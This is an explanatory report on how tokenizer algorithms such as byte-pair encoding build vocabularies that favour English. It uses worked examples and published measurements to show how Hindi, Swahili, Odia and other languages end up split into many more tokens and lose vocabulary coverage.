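# How English-heavy tokenizer vocabularies under-represent other languages, and what that does to accuracy

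## How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a list. The list is the model's vocabulary, and each entry is a token, which can be a whole word, part of a word (a subword), a letter, or one of the bytes a computer uses to store a letter. Developers usually build the list by counting which letter sequences occur most often in a large sample of text, and English usually dominates the sample. Common English words therefore tend to get their own entries, while many Hindi, Burmese or Swahili words are split into several tokens. This unequal splitting is easy to measure and researchers agree that it happens, but they disagree about how much it reduces accuracy and whether giving a language more entries restores what was lost.

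A single vocabulary can allow more than one way to split the same text. In an example from Kudo (2018), *Subword Regularization*, "Hello world" can become "_Hell", "o" and "_world" (the underscore stands for a space), which the model receives as 13586, 137, 255. It can also become "_H", "ello" and "_world", which the model receives as a different input, 320, 7363, 255. A tokenizer therefore needs a rule for choosing among possible splits as well as a list of tokens. The tokens need not mean anything. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, note that OpenAI's tokenizers split "encodings" into "enc" and "odings", whereas "telecommunications" is a single token for GPT-4. In both cases, the model has no direct access to the letters inside the tokens.

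The model represents each vocabulary entry as a vector, a row of numbers adjusted during training. Each time it generates a token, it also computes a score for every entry, so a larger vocabulary takes more memory and computing time. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has about 128,000 entries with 2,048 numbers each, or some 262 million numbers for the vocabulary alone. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compares ten tokenizers whose vocabularies range from about 32,000 to 200,000 entries. Developers settle the vocabulary before they train the model because the training text has to pass through the tokenizer first. Any entry they add afterwards starts with an untrained vector.

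Nearly all current models use a vocabulary of subwords, a compromise between whole words and single letters. No finite list of whole words is complete, because people keep coining names and compounds. German, for example, can write "sewage treatment plant" as the one word *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage*. Single letters would cover everything in their script but make sequences very long.

### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

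Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began in 1994 as Philip Gage's method for compressing data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Their procedure splits every word in a sample of text into letters, and the distinct letters form the first vocabulary. It then counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, and adds the result to the vocabulary. The procedure repeats these steps until it reaches the number of merges the developer has chosen, which is the only setting. The final vocabulary size is the number of letters plus the number of merges.

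Take a sample that contains "the" nine times, "then" three times and the Swahili word "watu" (people) twice. It has seven distinct letters.

| Merge | Pair joined | Times it occurs | The three words afterwards | Tokens in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | t·h·e, t·h·e·n, w·a·t·u | 47 |
| 1 | t + h | 12 | th·e, th·e·n, w·a·t·u | 35 |
| 2 | th + e | 12 | the, the·n, w·a·t·u | 23 |
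| 3 | the + n | 3 | the, then, w·a·t·u | 20 |
| 4 | w + a | 2 | the, then, wa·t·u | 18 |
| 5 | wa + t | 2 | the, then, wat·u | 16 |
| 6 | wat + u | 2 | the, then, watu | 14 |

At the start, "t + h" and "h + e" tie at twelve, and Sennrich and colleagues' code picks the pair it processed first. (Their version also adds an end-of-word symbol to each word, which this example omits.) A developer who stops after three merges has ten entries: the seven letters, "th", "the" and "then". Both English words are now single tokens, while "watu" is still four tokens and would take three more merges to join.

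The last column shows why the merges come in this order. *Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) proves that a merge shortens the sample by one token for each non-overlapping occurrence of the pair. Merging the most frequent pair therefore compresses the sample more than any other single merge, and "w + a", which saves two tokens, comes after every merge that saves three or more. Some vocabulary entries go to tokens that later merges leave unused. After the third merge, "th" no longer appears as a token in the sample, but it keeps its entry and its vector.

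To tokenize new text, the program splits each word into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. With the ten-entry vocabulary, "that" becomes "th", "a", "t". The Swahili word "tatu" (three) stays split into four letters because the program learned no merges for any of its letter pairs.

### WordPiece and Unigram

Two other common methods also score candidates using statistics of the sample. WordPiece, which Google used in its translation system and then in its language model BERT, grows a vocabulary by joining pairs, as BPE does. In its original form, it picks the pair that most raises the likelihood of the sample, which is the probability that a simple statistical model assigns to the text. A pair scores well if it is frequent and its halves occur together more often than chance would predict.

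The name now covers several different rules. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the goal as highest likelihood in one sentence and as fewest tokens in the next. Yavuz and colleagues add that the widely used software of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, follows the fewest-tokens version, while many descriptions divide a pair's count by the product of the counts of its two halves. These rules can select different pairs. On the toy sample, the original likelihood rule would join "h + e" first, while the dividing rule would start with the Swahili "w + a", because 2 ÷ (2 × 2) is larger than 12 ÷ (12 × 12).

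Kudo's Unigram method starts with an oversized list of tokens, such as all characters plus the most frequent letter sequences, and estimates each token's probability. It treats tokens as independent, so the probability of a segmentation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "the" has probability 0.05 and "n" has 0.01, splitting "then" into "the" + "n" has probability 0.0005, and the method uses the single token "then" instead if its probability is higher. The method then calculates how much the likelihood of the sample would fall if each token were removed. It keeps all single characters and the most useful of the other tokens (the top 80%, say), and repeats the process until the list reaches the intended size.

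BPE has become the norm for models that generate text. Van der Goot (2026), in *From Bytes to Subwords*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November 2025 and found that 226 used BPE, 181 used WordPiece and 88 used Unigram. All the models whose names give a parameter count in billions, which marks them as recent generative models, used BPE. The 500 models shared 255 distinct tokenizers, since many developers copy one from an earlier model.

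### Cuts that come before the counting

Sennrich and colleagues let BPE join letters only within a word. Most tokenizers keep a similar restriction, called pre-tokenization. Fixed rules first cut the text into chunks, usually at spaces and punctuation, and merges happen only inside a chunk. This prevents entries such as "the cat", but it also limits how few tokens a text can have. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) prove in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* that a text can never have fewer tokens than chunks, whatever the vocabulary size or the contents of the sample.

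Many tokenizers inherit a rule from OpenAI's GPT-2 that defines a word as an unbroken run of characters classed as letters in Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, a vowel after a consonant is normally written as a sign attached to that consonant, which Unicode classes as a mark, not a letter. The rule therefore cuts the word *nepālī*, six characters long, into six chunks. A rule that accepts marks leaves it whole. Regmi and colleagues trained two tokenizers on identical text, changing only this rule, and found that Nepali words took 4.78 tokens on average under the old rule and 1.58 under the corrected one. English needed about 2% more tokens after the correction, because some of the merges now went to Nepali words. Of the popular text-generation models they classified, 63.3% still used the letters-only rule, although it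 does no harm in a model that handles only Latin script.

Splitting text at spaces does little to separate words in Chinese, Japanese or Thai, which are written without spaces between them. *SentencePiece* (2018) describes a tokenizer program that treats the space as an ordinary character, so Japanese and Chinese text needs no separate word splitter.

### Bytes, and characters without an entry

Computers store nearly all text in UTF-8, which encodes each character as one to four bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. A basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Devanagari character three. Van der Goot compares words for "children". Danish *børn* takes five bytes because *ø* needs two, Ukrainian *діти* takes eight for its four letters, and Chinese 孩子们 takes nine for its three characters.

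When a tokenizer meets a character that has no entry in its vocabulary, it can substitute a placeholder called the unknown token. The model then can't tell which character was there, because all unknown characters get the same placeholder. Google's translation system kept roughly 500 basic characters for Western languages, and more for Asian ones, and replaced the rest with a placeholder. Byte fallback avoids this loss by giving each of the 256 byte values an entry, so the tokenizer can spell out any missing character as its bytes. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) reports that the tokenizer for GPT-SW3, a model for the Nordic languages, has entries for the characters that make up 99.99% of the sample and uses byte fallback for the rarest.

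GPT-2 and many later models start BPE from bytes. This lets them encode any text, but merges have to build multi-byte characters before they can build words. A Devanagari character needs two merges to become one token. Without them, it can take three tokens, while a Latin letter takes one. Some vocabulary entries are therefore only fragments of characters. Haslett and Cai found GPT-4 tokens that consist of the first two bytes of a Chinese character, or of a space plus half an Arabic letter. Models that process bytes directly, without merges, avoid these fragments but have to process longer sequences.

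### Measures of splitting and of prediction

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = tokens ÷ words

With the ten-entry vocabulary above, "the then watu" has six tokens and three words, so its fertility is 2. Fertility is 1 for the English words alone and 4 for the Swahili word. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) credits the measure to Ács (2019). Fertility depends on what counts as a word, so it is a coarse guide for languages that pack a lot of grammar into one word. For languages without spaces between words, Regmi and colleagues leave it undefined and count tokens per 100 characters instead.

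The token premium gets round the problem by comparing translations of the same text:

token premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in the English translation

A sentence that takes 25 tokens in Hindi and 10 in English has a premium of 2.5. Churchill and Skiena compute this ratio for each sentence and then average the results.

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define the byte premium, the same comparison without any tokenizer:

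byte premium = bytes in the language ÷ bytes in the English translation

The English word "children" takes eight bytes, so the Chinese word above has a byte premium of 9 ÷ 8, or about 1.1. Chinese characters take more bytes each than English letters, but a text needs fewer of them. Burmese has no such offset, and Arnett and colleagues put its premium at 5.10. They found a premium of 4.34 for Georgian, which means that a gigabyte of Georgian text holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. Data sizes in bytes therefore overstate how much content a model was trained on in such languages.

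Bits per byte (BPB) concerns the trained model. A model assigns a probability to each next token, and its loss on that token, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter. BPB adds up the loss over a text and divides by the text's length in bytes:

BPB = (tokens ÷ bytes) × average loss per token in bits

Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 100-byte text into 25 tokens, with an average loss of 4 bits per token, and another's splits it into 50 tokens, with an average loss of 2 bits. The second model looks twice as good per token, but both have a total loss of 100 bits on the text, or 1 bit per byte (BPB). Training software normally reports loss in natural logarithms, so the formula in *Byte Language Models* (2026) also divides by ln 2, about 0.693.

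Bits per byte (BPB) is the usual measure for comparing models with different tokenizers, but it can favour some vocabulary sizes regardless of what a model has learned. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) applied it to untrained models that give every token the same probability. BPB was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries on English text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. A lower BPB also doesn't guarantee better answers. In one set of models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, the correlation between BPB and the score on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, where a strong link would be close to −1.

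Comparing bits per byte (BPB) between languages is even riskier, because the same content takes more bytes in some scripts, which lowers the BPB. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested separate models for ten languages and found that BPB rankings were almost exactly the reverse of byte-count rankings (a rank correlation of −0.94). BPB can compare two tokenizers on the same Hindi text, but it cannot show whether a model is better at Hindi than at English.

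### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Studies of tokenizers usually group languages by how much digital text is available for training. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) classes languages such as English, Spanish, Russian and Mandarin as high-resource, Hindi, Arabic, Turkish and Thai as medium, and Chichewa, Inuktitut and Guarani as low. The boundaries are conventions, and *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on machine translation for 1,600 languages, calls the definition of low-resource "somewhat arbitrary" because new data can appear at any time. It also adds a category for extremely low-resource languages. Other researchers also consider a language's social standing or the availability of dictionaries and trained specialists.

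Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that researchers had used "low-resource" or a similar label for 1,073 languages in the titles and abstracts of their papers. These languages have anywhere from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Massoud and Ahmadi also created an index that
 scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 based on the texts, models, tests and reference works available for each. Of these languages, 73.6% score below 10, and more than half of those score zero.

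## Why counting frequencies favours the largest language

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) counts strings across the whole sample without separating languages. A string that occurs 10,000 times in English text therefore enters the vocabulary before one that occurs 9,000 times in Swahili text, even if the English string is rare in English and the Swahili one is an everyday word. A string's count depends on how common it is within its language and on the language's tokenizer share, meaning its share of the text used to build the tokenizer. If that share is small enough, even the language's common words get no vocabulary entry.

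Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, state the idea as a threshold: a string becomes a token if its count in the sample reaches a cut-off. The developer doesn't choose the cut-off directly. It follows from the vocabulary size, because a larger vocabulary leaves room for more merges and so reaches down to rarer strings. For each language, the cut-off translates into a minimum frequency:

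minimum frequency within the language = cut-off ÷ (words in the sample × tokenizer share)

A language with half the share needs words that are twice as common.

Jain and colleagues built this model to detect whether a particular dataset was part of a tokenizer's sample. Common strings clear the cut-off with or without the dataset, so the researchers looked for rare tokens that the dataset could have pushed over it. Their detector was more accurate overall than the best earlier method, and needed 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers where that method used 96. This is some evidence that a simple cut-off describes real tokenizers reasonably well.

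### A worked example

In an invented example, a sample has 10 billion words, of which 90% are English and 0.1% are Swahili, and every word that occurs at least 9,000 times gets a vocabulary entry. The sample has 9 billion English words, so an English word qualifies even if it makes up only one in a million of them. A Swahili word has to make up about one in 1,111 of the 10 million Swahili words.

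How many words are that common? Zipf's law gives a rough answer. It holds that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. If a language has 500,000 different words (word types), the word at rank *r* makes up this fraction of running text:

frequency = 1 ÷ (13.7 × *r*)

Dividing by 13.7, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500,000, makes the frequencies add up to one. English words occur more often than once in a million words down to about rank 73,000. Swahili words occur more often than once in 1,111 words only down to rank 81.

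| Tokenizer share | Rarest word with an entry | Words with an entry | Running text they cover | Tokens per word, if every other word takes four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (English) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 73,000 | 86% | 1.4 |
| 9.9% (third language) | 1 in 110,000 | 8,000 | 70% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% (Swahili) | 1 in 1,111 | 81 | 36% | 2.9 |

English has 900 times as many vocabulary entries as Swahili, but Swahili needs only about twice as many tokens per word. Under Zipf's law, a language's number of entries grows in proportion to its share of the training text, while the amount of its text those entries cover grows with the logarithm of that share. Ten times the share brings ten times the entries but only about 17 more percentage points of coverage. The few dozen most common words in any language make up much of its text, and they are mostly grammatical words, such as Swahili *na* (and) and *ya*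 (of). A language's token count can therefore be moderate even when nearly all its nouns and verbs are split into pieces.

Common words make up more of real text than the formula predicts. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most common words cover 74.4% of one large collection of English web text and 75.5% of another, compared with about 61% under the formula. They also trained English tokenizers of different sizes. With 24,000 entries, more than 95% of those common words were already single tokens, and enlarging the vocabulary to 196,000 mainly added rarer words. Past a certain point, extra entries do little to shorten English text.

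BPE goes on adding them because it counts only tokens saved in the sample. In the example, the English word at rank 73,000 and the Swahili word at rank 81 both occur about 9,000 times, so an entry for either saves about the same number of tokens. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of BPE as maximising the compression rate, which is the total length of the whole corpus divided by its number of tokens. The more text a language has, the more it affects this ratio. The goal is sensible for a developer who expects the model to process the same mix of languages and wants to save computing time overall, but it ignores how the tokens are spread among languages.

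### What the example leaves out

BPE merges pairs of pieces rather than adding whole words, and each merge changes the units used in the next count, so strings don't enter the vocabulary independently of one another. Jain and colleagues call their threshold an idealization for this reason. A piece can also be far more common than any word that contains it. Swahili *wa-* begins *watu* (people), *watoto* (children) and a great many verb forms, so "wa" may get an entry when none of those words does. Words without their own entry are therefore split less severely than if they fell back to single letters. Long words, however, use up extra entries, because each intermediate piece needs one too.

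Languages written in the same script also share entries. The count for *casa* (house) combines its occurrences in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, so the word can reach a cut-off that it would miss in one of them alone. Swahili text can use entries learned from English, though these may not match the parts of Swahili words, as when "the" is used for the start of *thelathini* (thirty). Nepali text can use entries learned from Hindi, since both languages use Devanagari. Thai and Greek have very few other languages to share entries with.

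In tokenizers that start from bytes, a language whose letters take several bytes is at a further disadvantage, because some of its merges go to building letters. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the first 50 merges of GPT-4o's tokenizer. One joins the two bytes that begin half of the characters in the Devanagari block, and another does the same for Georgian, but neither completes a letter. The cut-off also applies to whole letters. If the 0.1% language in the example averaged five letters a word, a letter would have to make up about one in 5,600 of its letters to become a token. Most letters of an alphabet would be common enough, but many characters in a script with hundreds or thousands would not.

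The example varies only each language's share of the training text, but languages differ in other ways too. Tokenizers trained on equal amounts of text in each language still split some languages into more tokens than others.

### Changing the shares before counting

Developers can leave BPE as it is and change the sample. The usual method is temperature sampling, which draws text from each language with a probability proportional to its natural share raised to a power α (alpha) between 0 and 1:

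p = share^α ÷ sum of share^α over all languages

With α = 1 the shares stay as they are, and with α = 0 all languages get the same share. Values in between shrink the large languages and enlarge the small ones. For the three shares in the example and α = 0.3:

| Language | Natural share | Share^0.3 | New share | Words with an entry | Running text they cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.969 | 61% | 49,000 | 83% |
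| Third language | 9.9% | 0.500 | 31% | 25,000 | 78% |
| Swahili | 0.1% | 0.126 | 8% | 6,400 | 68% |

The total vocabulary is still about 81,000 words. English has a third fewer entries, but its coverage falls by only three points because the removed words are rare. Swahili's coverage rises by 32 points.

Many papers report the temperature τ (tau), which is 1 ÷ α, instead of α. According to *UNIMAX* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023), Google's mBERT used τ = 1.43 (α = 0.7), Meta's XLM used 2 (α = 0.5), and Meta's XLM-R and Google's mT5 used 3.33 (α = 0.3). Foroutan and colleagues describe a temperature of 3.3 as standard practice. They add that developers usually want the tokenizer's training mix to match the model's.

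Temperature sampling has to repeat the text of small languages. In the example, 10 million Swahili words fill 790 million places, so each text appears about 79 times. The repeats raise the counts without adding new words, and a phrase that happened to occur 114 times in the original text now reaches the cut-off of 9,000. Repetition harms the model more directly if its training text follows the same mix. Chung and colleagues calculated that with τ = 3.33 and a trillion tokens of training, the smallest languages in mC4, a multilingual collection of web text, would repeat more than 100 times. Their larger models began to overfit on Yoruba, the smallest, memorising the repeated texts and getting worse at predicting new ones.

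An alternative, UniMax, limits how many times each language's text is repeated. It starts with a fixed budget of text and goes through the languages from smallest to largest. At each step, it divides the remaining budget equally among the languages that have not yet received a share. If the current language can fill its share without repeating its text more than *N* times, it gets the full share. Otherwise, it gets *N* copies of its text, and the rest of its share returns to the budget.

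With a budget of 3 billion words, the three languages of the example and *N* = 10, an equal share would be 1 billion words each. Ten copies of the Swahili text come to only 100 million, so Swahili gets that amount, or 3.3% of the total. The other two languages get 1.45 billion each, or 48.3%. With *N* = 1, Swahili would get 0.3%. UniMax thus divides the text more evenly than temperature sampling among languages with plenty of it, but it can give the smallest languages a lower share. In an updated version of mC4, English makes up 46.58% of the characters and Swahili about 0.01%. A temperature of 3.33 changes these shares to 5.75% and 0.51%. UniMax changes them to 3.22% and 0.09% for a full training run, and to 1.48% and 0.72% for a run an eighth as long, since a smaller budget needs less text from each language.

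Chung and colleagues trained a separate 256,000-entry vocabulary for each sampling rule, which allows a rough check of the threshold argument on real text. The text shares in this table come from the updated mC4.

| | Natural shares (τ = 1): text | Natural shares (τ = 1): entries | τ = 3.33: text | τ = 3.33: entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.32% | 0.3% | 1.29% | 0.9% |
| Devanagari (Hindi, Marathi, Nepali) | 0.35% | 0.5% | about 2.6% | 2.2% |

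A language's share of the vocabulary follows its share of the text fairly closely, as the argument predicts. Entries in Latin script fell from 67% to 54% of the vocabulary, and tokens of ten or more characters fell from 15.9% to 7.5%. Chung and colleagues explain the drop in long tokens in much the same way, saying that when a few large languages dominate the sample, more entries go to their rare words. Models trained with UniMax also scored slightly better on most tests, but their training text changed along with the tokenizer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the vocabulary alone.

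Both rules set the mix by a formula without checking how many tokens result. In *TREX*, Won, Yoo and colleagues (2026) trained 512 small tokenizers on random mixes of 19 languages, recorded how many tokens each one needed, and fitted a statistical model that predicts this number from the mix. Its predictions were off by about 2% on average. They then searched for the mix predicted to need the fewest tokens and trained a full-size tokenizer on it. On translated text, this tokenizer needed about 3% fewer tokens than one trained on equal shares of each language. The gain was small, and the search again minimised the total over all languages.

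### The mix behind commercial tokenizers

Companies seldom publish what text they used to train a tokenizer, but many publish the tokenizer itself, including the order of its merges. Hayase and colleagues used that order to infer the mix of text in the training sample. BPE joins the most frequent pair in the sample at each step, so each merge limits what that mix could have been.

Suppose, as an illustration, that "th" occurs 30 times per thousand pairs in English and twice in Swahili, while "wa" occurs 3 times in English and 28 times in Swahili. If a tokenizer for these two languages joined "th" before "wa", the English share *e* must satisfy:

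30*e* + 2(1 − *e*) ≥ 3*e* + 28(1 − *e*)

English then made up at least 49% of the sample. If the tokenizer next joined "wa" before "ou", which occurs 8 times in English and once in Swahili, the same calculation shows that English made up at most 84%. Hayase and colleagues applied this method to the first 30,000 merges and 116 categories of text, counting pairs in public text from each category. Their counts can't match the original sample exactly, so some of the inequalities contradict each other. They use a linear program (a standard method for optimizing under many linear constraints) to find the mix that violates the inequalities least.

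In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixes of ten languages, the method's error for each language was typically about 0.015 percentage points. The error rose to about 1.7 points when the counts came from Wikipedia but the tokenizers had been trained on general web text. The error was about 0.9 points for tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, as those of Llama and Gemma do.

| Tokenizer | English | Other languages | Code | Hindi (part of other languages) |
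|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 34.2% | 3.2% | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8% | 3.7% | 57.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 1 and 2 | 49.1% | 31.7% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma | 45.7% | 28.4% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.2% | 39.0% | 32.8% | 1.4% |
| Mistral NeMo | 35.1% | 46.6% | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 21.3% | 48.5% | 30.2% | 1.7% |

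English's share of the tokenizer training text fell from nearly all of it in GPT-2 to less than a third in GPT-4o. English was still by far the largest language in GPT-4o's mix, followed by French at 2.9%. Code also adds some English, because programmers tend to use English words for names. An old mix can also persist in a newer tokenizer. For Llama 3, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own, so its multilingual text influenced only about a fifth of the list.

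By these estimates, English had about 20 times Hindi's share in GPT-4o's sample. The difference in words must have been larger, since Hayase and colleagues measured shares in bytes and Devanagari takes three bytes per character.

The figures for the smallest languages are much less certain. Swahili's share is estimated at 0.0% for every tokenizer, which only means less than 0.05%, and the counts came from a single megabyte of Swahili text. Hungarian's share is also estimated at 0.0% for GPT-4o, but this is doubtful because of a result from Won and colleagues, who trained a tokenizer on a mix modelled on GPT-4o's. On web text, their tokenizer needed about 20% more tokens than the real GPT-4o tokenizer for Hungarian, but fewer for each of the other 18 languages. OpenAI's sample therefore probably contained more Hungarian than estimated.

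A newer method uses each token's position in the vocabulary. BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so tokens with low numbers tend to be frequent, and Zipf's law suggests a simple relation between a token's number and its frequency. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, measured this relation on known text, used it to estimate token frequencies in unknown text, and added up the results by language. On a mix of equal parts English, French, Chinese and Japanese, their average relative error was about 3%. The earlier method had an error of about 9%, overestimating English and French and underestimating Chinese and Japanese. If GPT-4o's figures have the same bias, English made up somewhat less than 28% of the sample, but an error of that size would hardly affect a twentyfold gap. Nobody outside the companies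 can check either method on the tokenizers of ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek, because their training text is secret. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (October 2026) still relies on the 2024 estimates, which it rescales to 43.0% English and 2.9% Chinese, Japanese and Korean together for GPT-4o.

Token numbers can also show what kind of text made up a language's share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, found that more than 40% of GPT-4o's tokens longer than two Chinese characters refer to pornography or online gambling. They estimate that web pages related to one such topic made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese data. Spam repeats the same phrases, which a frequency count favours, so even the entries a language does get may be of little use to its speakers. OpenAI kept this vocabulary for its later models up to GPT-5.

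A tokenizer and its model can be trained on different mixes of text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the model's own pretraining data as the source of the tokenizers for Llama, Gemini, GPT-3 and DeepSeek. But GPT-3 reused GPT-2's tokenizer, and Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23.1% of the text used to train Llama's tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model. A language's share of the tokenizer's training text can therefore differ from its share of the model's, and a low score in that language may come from either share.

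## Which letters, word parts and words are in the vocabulary

Anyone can count the entries in a published vocabulary, whereas the text behind a tokenizer can only be estimated indirectly. The entries for a script largely determine how finely its words are split. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) describes three cases for Indian scripts, whose characters take three bytes each. If the vocabulary has no entries for a script's letters, each letter takes about three tokens. If it has entries for letters and word parts, a word takes roughly two or three tokens, and if it has entries for whole words, a common word takes one or two.

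### Letters

In *Efficiency Measured in English*, Pramod (2026) looked up the characters of nine Indian scripts, plus Latin and Perso-Arabic, in the vocabularies of three models. TinyLlama is a text generator with 1.1 billion parameters and 32,000 vocabulary entries. mBERT, Google's 2018 model for 104 languages, has about 120,000 entries, and MuRIL, a later Google model for Indian languages, has 197,000. In the table, "letters" is the percentage of a script's Unicode characters that have their own entry. The other figures come from running each tokenizer on 400 machine-translated sentences per script.

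| Script | TinyLlama: letters | TinyLlama: tokens per word | TinyLlama: tokens that are raw bytes | mBERT: letters | mBERT: tokens per word | MuRIL: letters | MuRIL: tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 50% | 1.34 | 0.0% | 47% | 1.32 | 20% | 1.23 |
| Perso-Arabic | 20% | 4.84 | 9.8% | 38% | 1.77 | 47% | 1.25 |
| Devanagari | 30% | 6.67 | 9.6% | 67% | 2.70 | 72% | 1.40 |
| Bengali | 24% | 9.59 | 40.3% | 75% | 3.74 | 78% | 1.45 |
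| Tamil | 26% | 11.32 | 19.7% | 65% | 3.87 | 64% | 1.69 |
| Gurmukhi (Punjabi) | 5% | 11.57 | 81.7% | 78% | 2.73 | 84% | 1.34 |
| Malayalam | 28% | 11.79 | 18.1% | 59% | 5.22 | 59% | 2.26 |
| Gujarati | 1% | 15.42 | 89.3% | 78% | 3.53 | 80% | 1.50 |
| Odia | 0% | 18.02 | 93.6% | 0% | 1.10 | 78% | 1.59 |
| Telugu | 1% | 21.04 | 91.2% | 63% | 3.85 | 63% | 2.02 |
| Kannada | 2% | 22.60 | 89.4% | 80% | 4.32 | 82% | 1.75 |

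TinyLlama's vocabulary covers only half of the Latin characters in Unicode, although the model was made mainly for English, because many of those characters rarely occur in text. So the letter percentages are better for comparing vocabularies on one script than for comparing scripts.

TinyLlama has no entry for any Odia character. Single bytes make up 93.6% of its Odia tokens, and the rest are spaces, digits and punctuation. Pramod also confirmed the gap by comparing tokens per word with bytes per word, which should be equal if a vocabulary lacks a script completely. The Odia words averaged 18.1 bytes and 18.02 tokens. Gujarati, Telugu and Kannada words took between 90% and 95% as many tokens as bytes. Kannada has more tokens per word than Odia because its words are longer, at about 25 bytes each.

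TinyLlama has entries for only 28% of Malayalam characters, but they must be the common ones, because the tokenizer split at most about 7% of the characters in the Malayalam sentences into bytes. Malayalam still takes nearly 12 tokens per word, apparently because the vocabulary has hardly any Malayalam entries longer than a letter. Coverage doesn't follow the number of speakers, since Telugu has more speakers than Malayalam or Tamil but far fewer entries for its letters. Pramod attributes the differences in coverage to how much of each language is on the web, though the study doesn't measure that.

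Splitting words into many tokens limits how much text a model can process at once. TinyLlama can process 2,048 tokens, which is enough for 1,528 words in Latin script but only 91 in Kannada.

Developers often look for tokenizer problems by counting unknown tokens. This check can't detect missing letters in a tokenizer with byte fallback, which never produces an unknown token. TinyLlama's unknown-token rate is 0.0% for every script, including Odia. Training also runs without errors, so a developer who doesn't count byte tokens separately may never notice the missing letters.

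mBERT seems to do best on Odia, with 1.10 tokens per word, fewer than it needs for Latin script. However, 87.9% of those tokens are unknown. mBERT has no Odia letters and no byte fallback, so nearly every Odia word becomes an unknown token. A ten-word sentence turns into about eleven tokens, nine or ten of them identical. TinyLlama's bytes at least preserve the text, and a model could in principle learn to interpret them. Low fertility is therefore a good sign only if there are few unknown tokens.

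MuRIL uses between 1.23 and 2.26 tokens per word on all eleven scripts, without producing unknown tokens or falling back to bytes, although it has about a fifth as many parameters as TinyLlama. Pramod concludes that vocabulary, not the number of parameters, limits small models in these languages. This is true of splitting, which depends only on the tokenizer, but the study did not measure accuracy. Letter coverage explains only part of the difference in splitting. mBERT and MuRIL cover nearly the same share of Kannada characters, yet mBERT uses 4.32 tokens per word and MuRIL 1.75, so MuRIL must have more entries for longer pieces of Kannada words.

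### Letters in newer vocabularies

TinyLlama uses an old vocabulary, copied from Meta's Llama 2 (2023). The recent tokenizers compared in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* have between 100,000 and 248,000 entries, though some small models, such as MobileLLM, still have 32,000.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran three current tokenizers on public text in 33 languages. They counted single-byte tokens with values from 128 to 255, which appear only when a tokenizer has split a character. The table shows these tokens as a share of all tokens in web text.

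| Language | Qwen3.8 (248,000 entries) | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash (200,000) | MiniCPM5-2B (131,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| Chinese | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Korean | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| Hindi | 0.1% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Thai | 0.06% | 13.4% | 0.3% |
| Telugu | 1.1% | 20.1% | 45.7% |
| Kannada | 2.0% | 46.0% | 38.6% |
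| Burmese | 6.4% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Lao | 16.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

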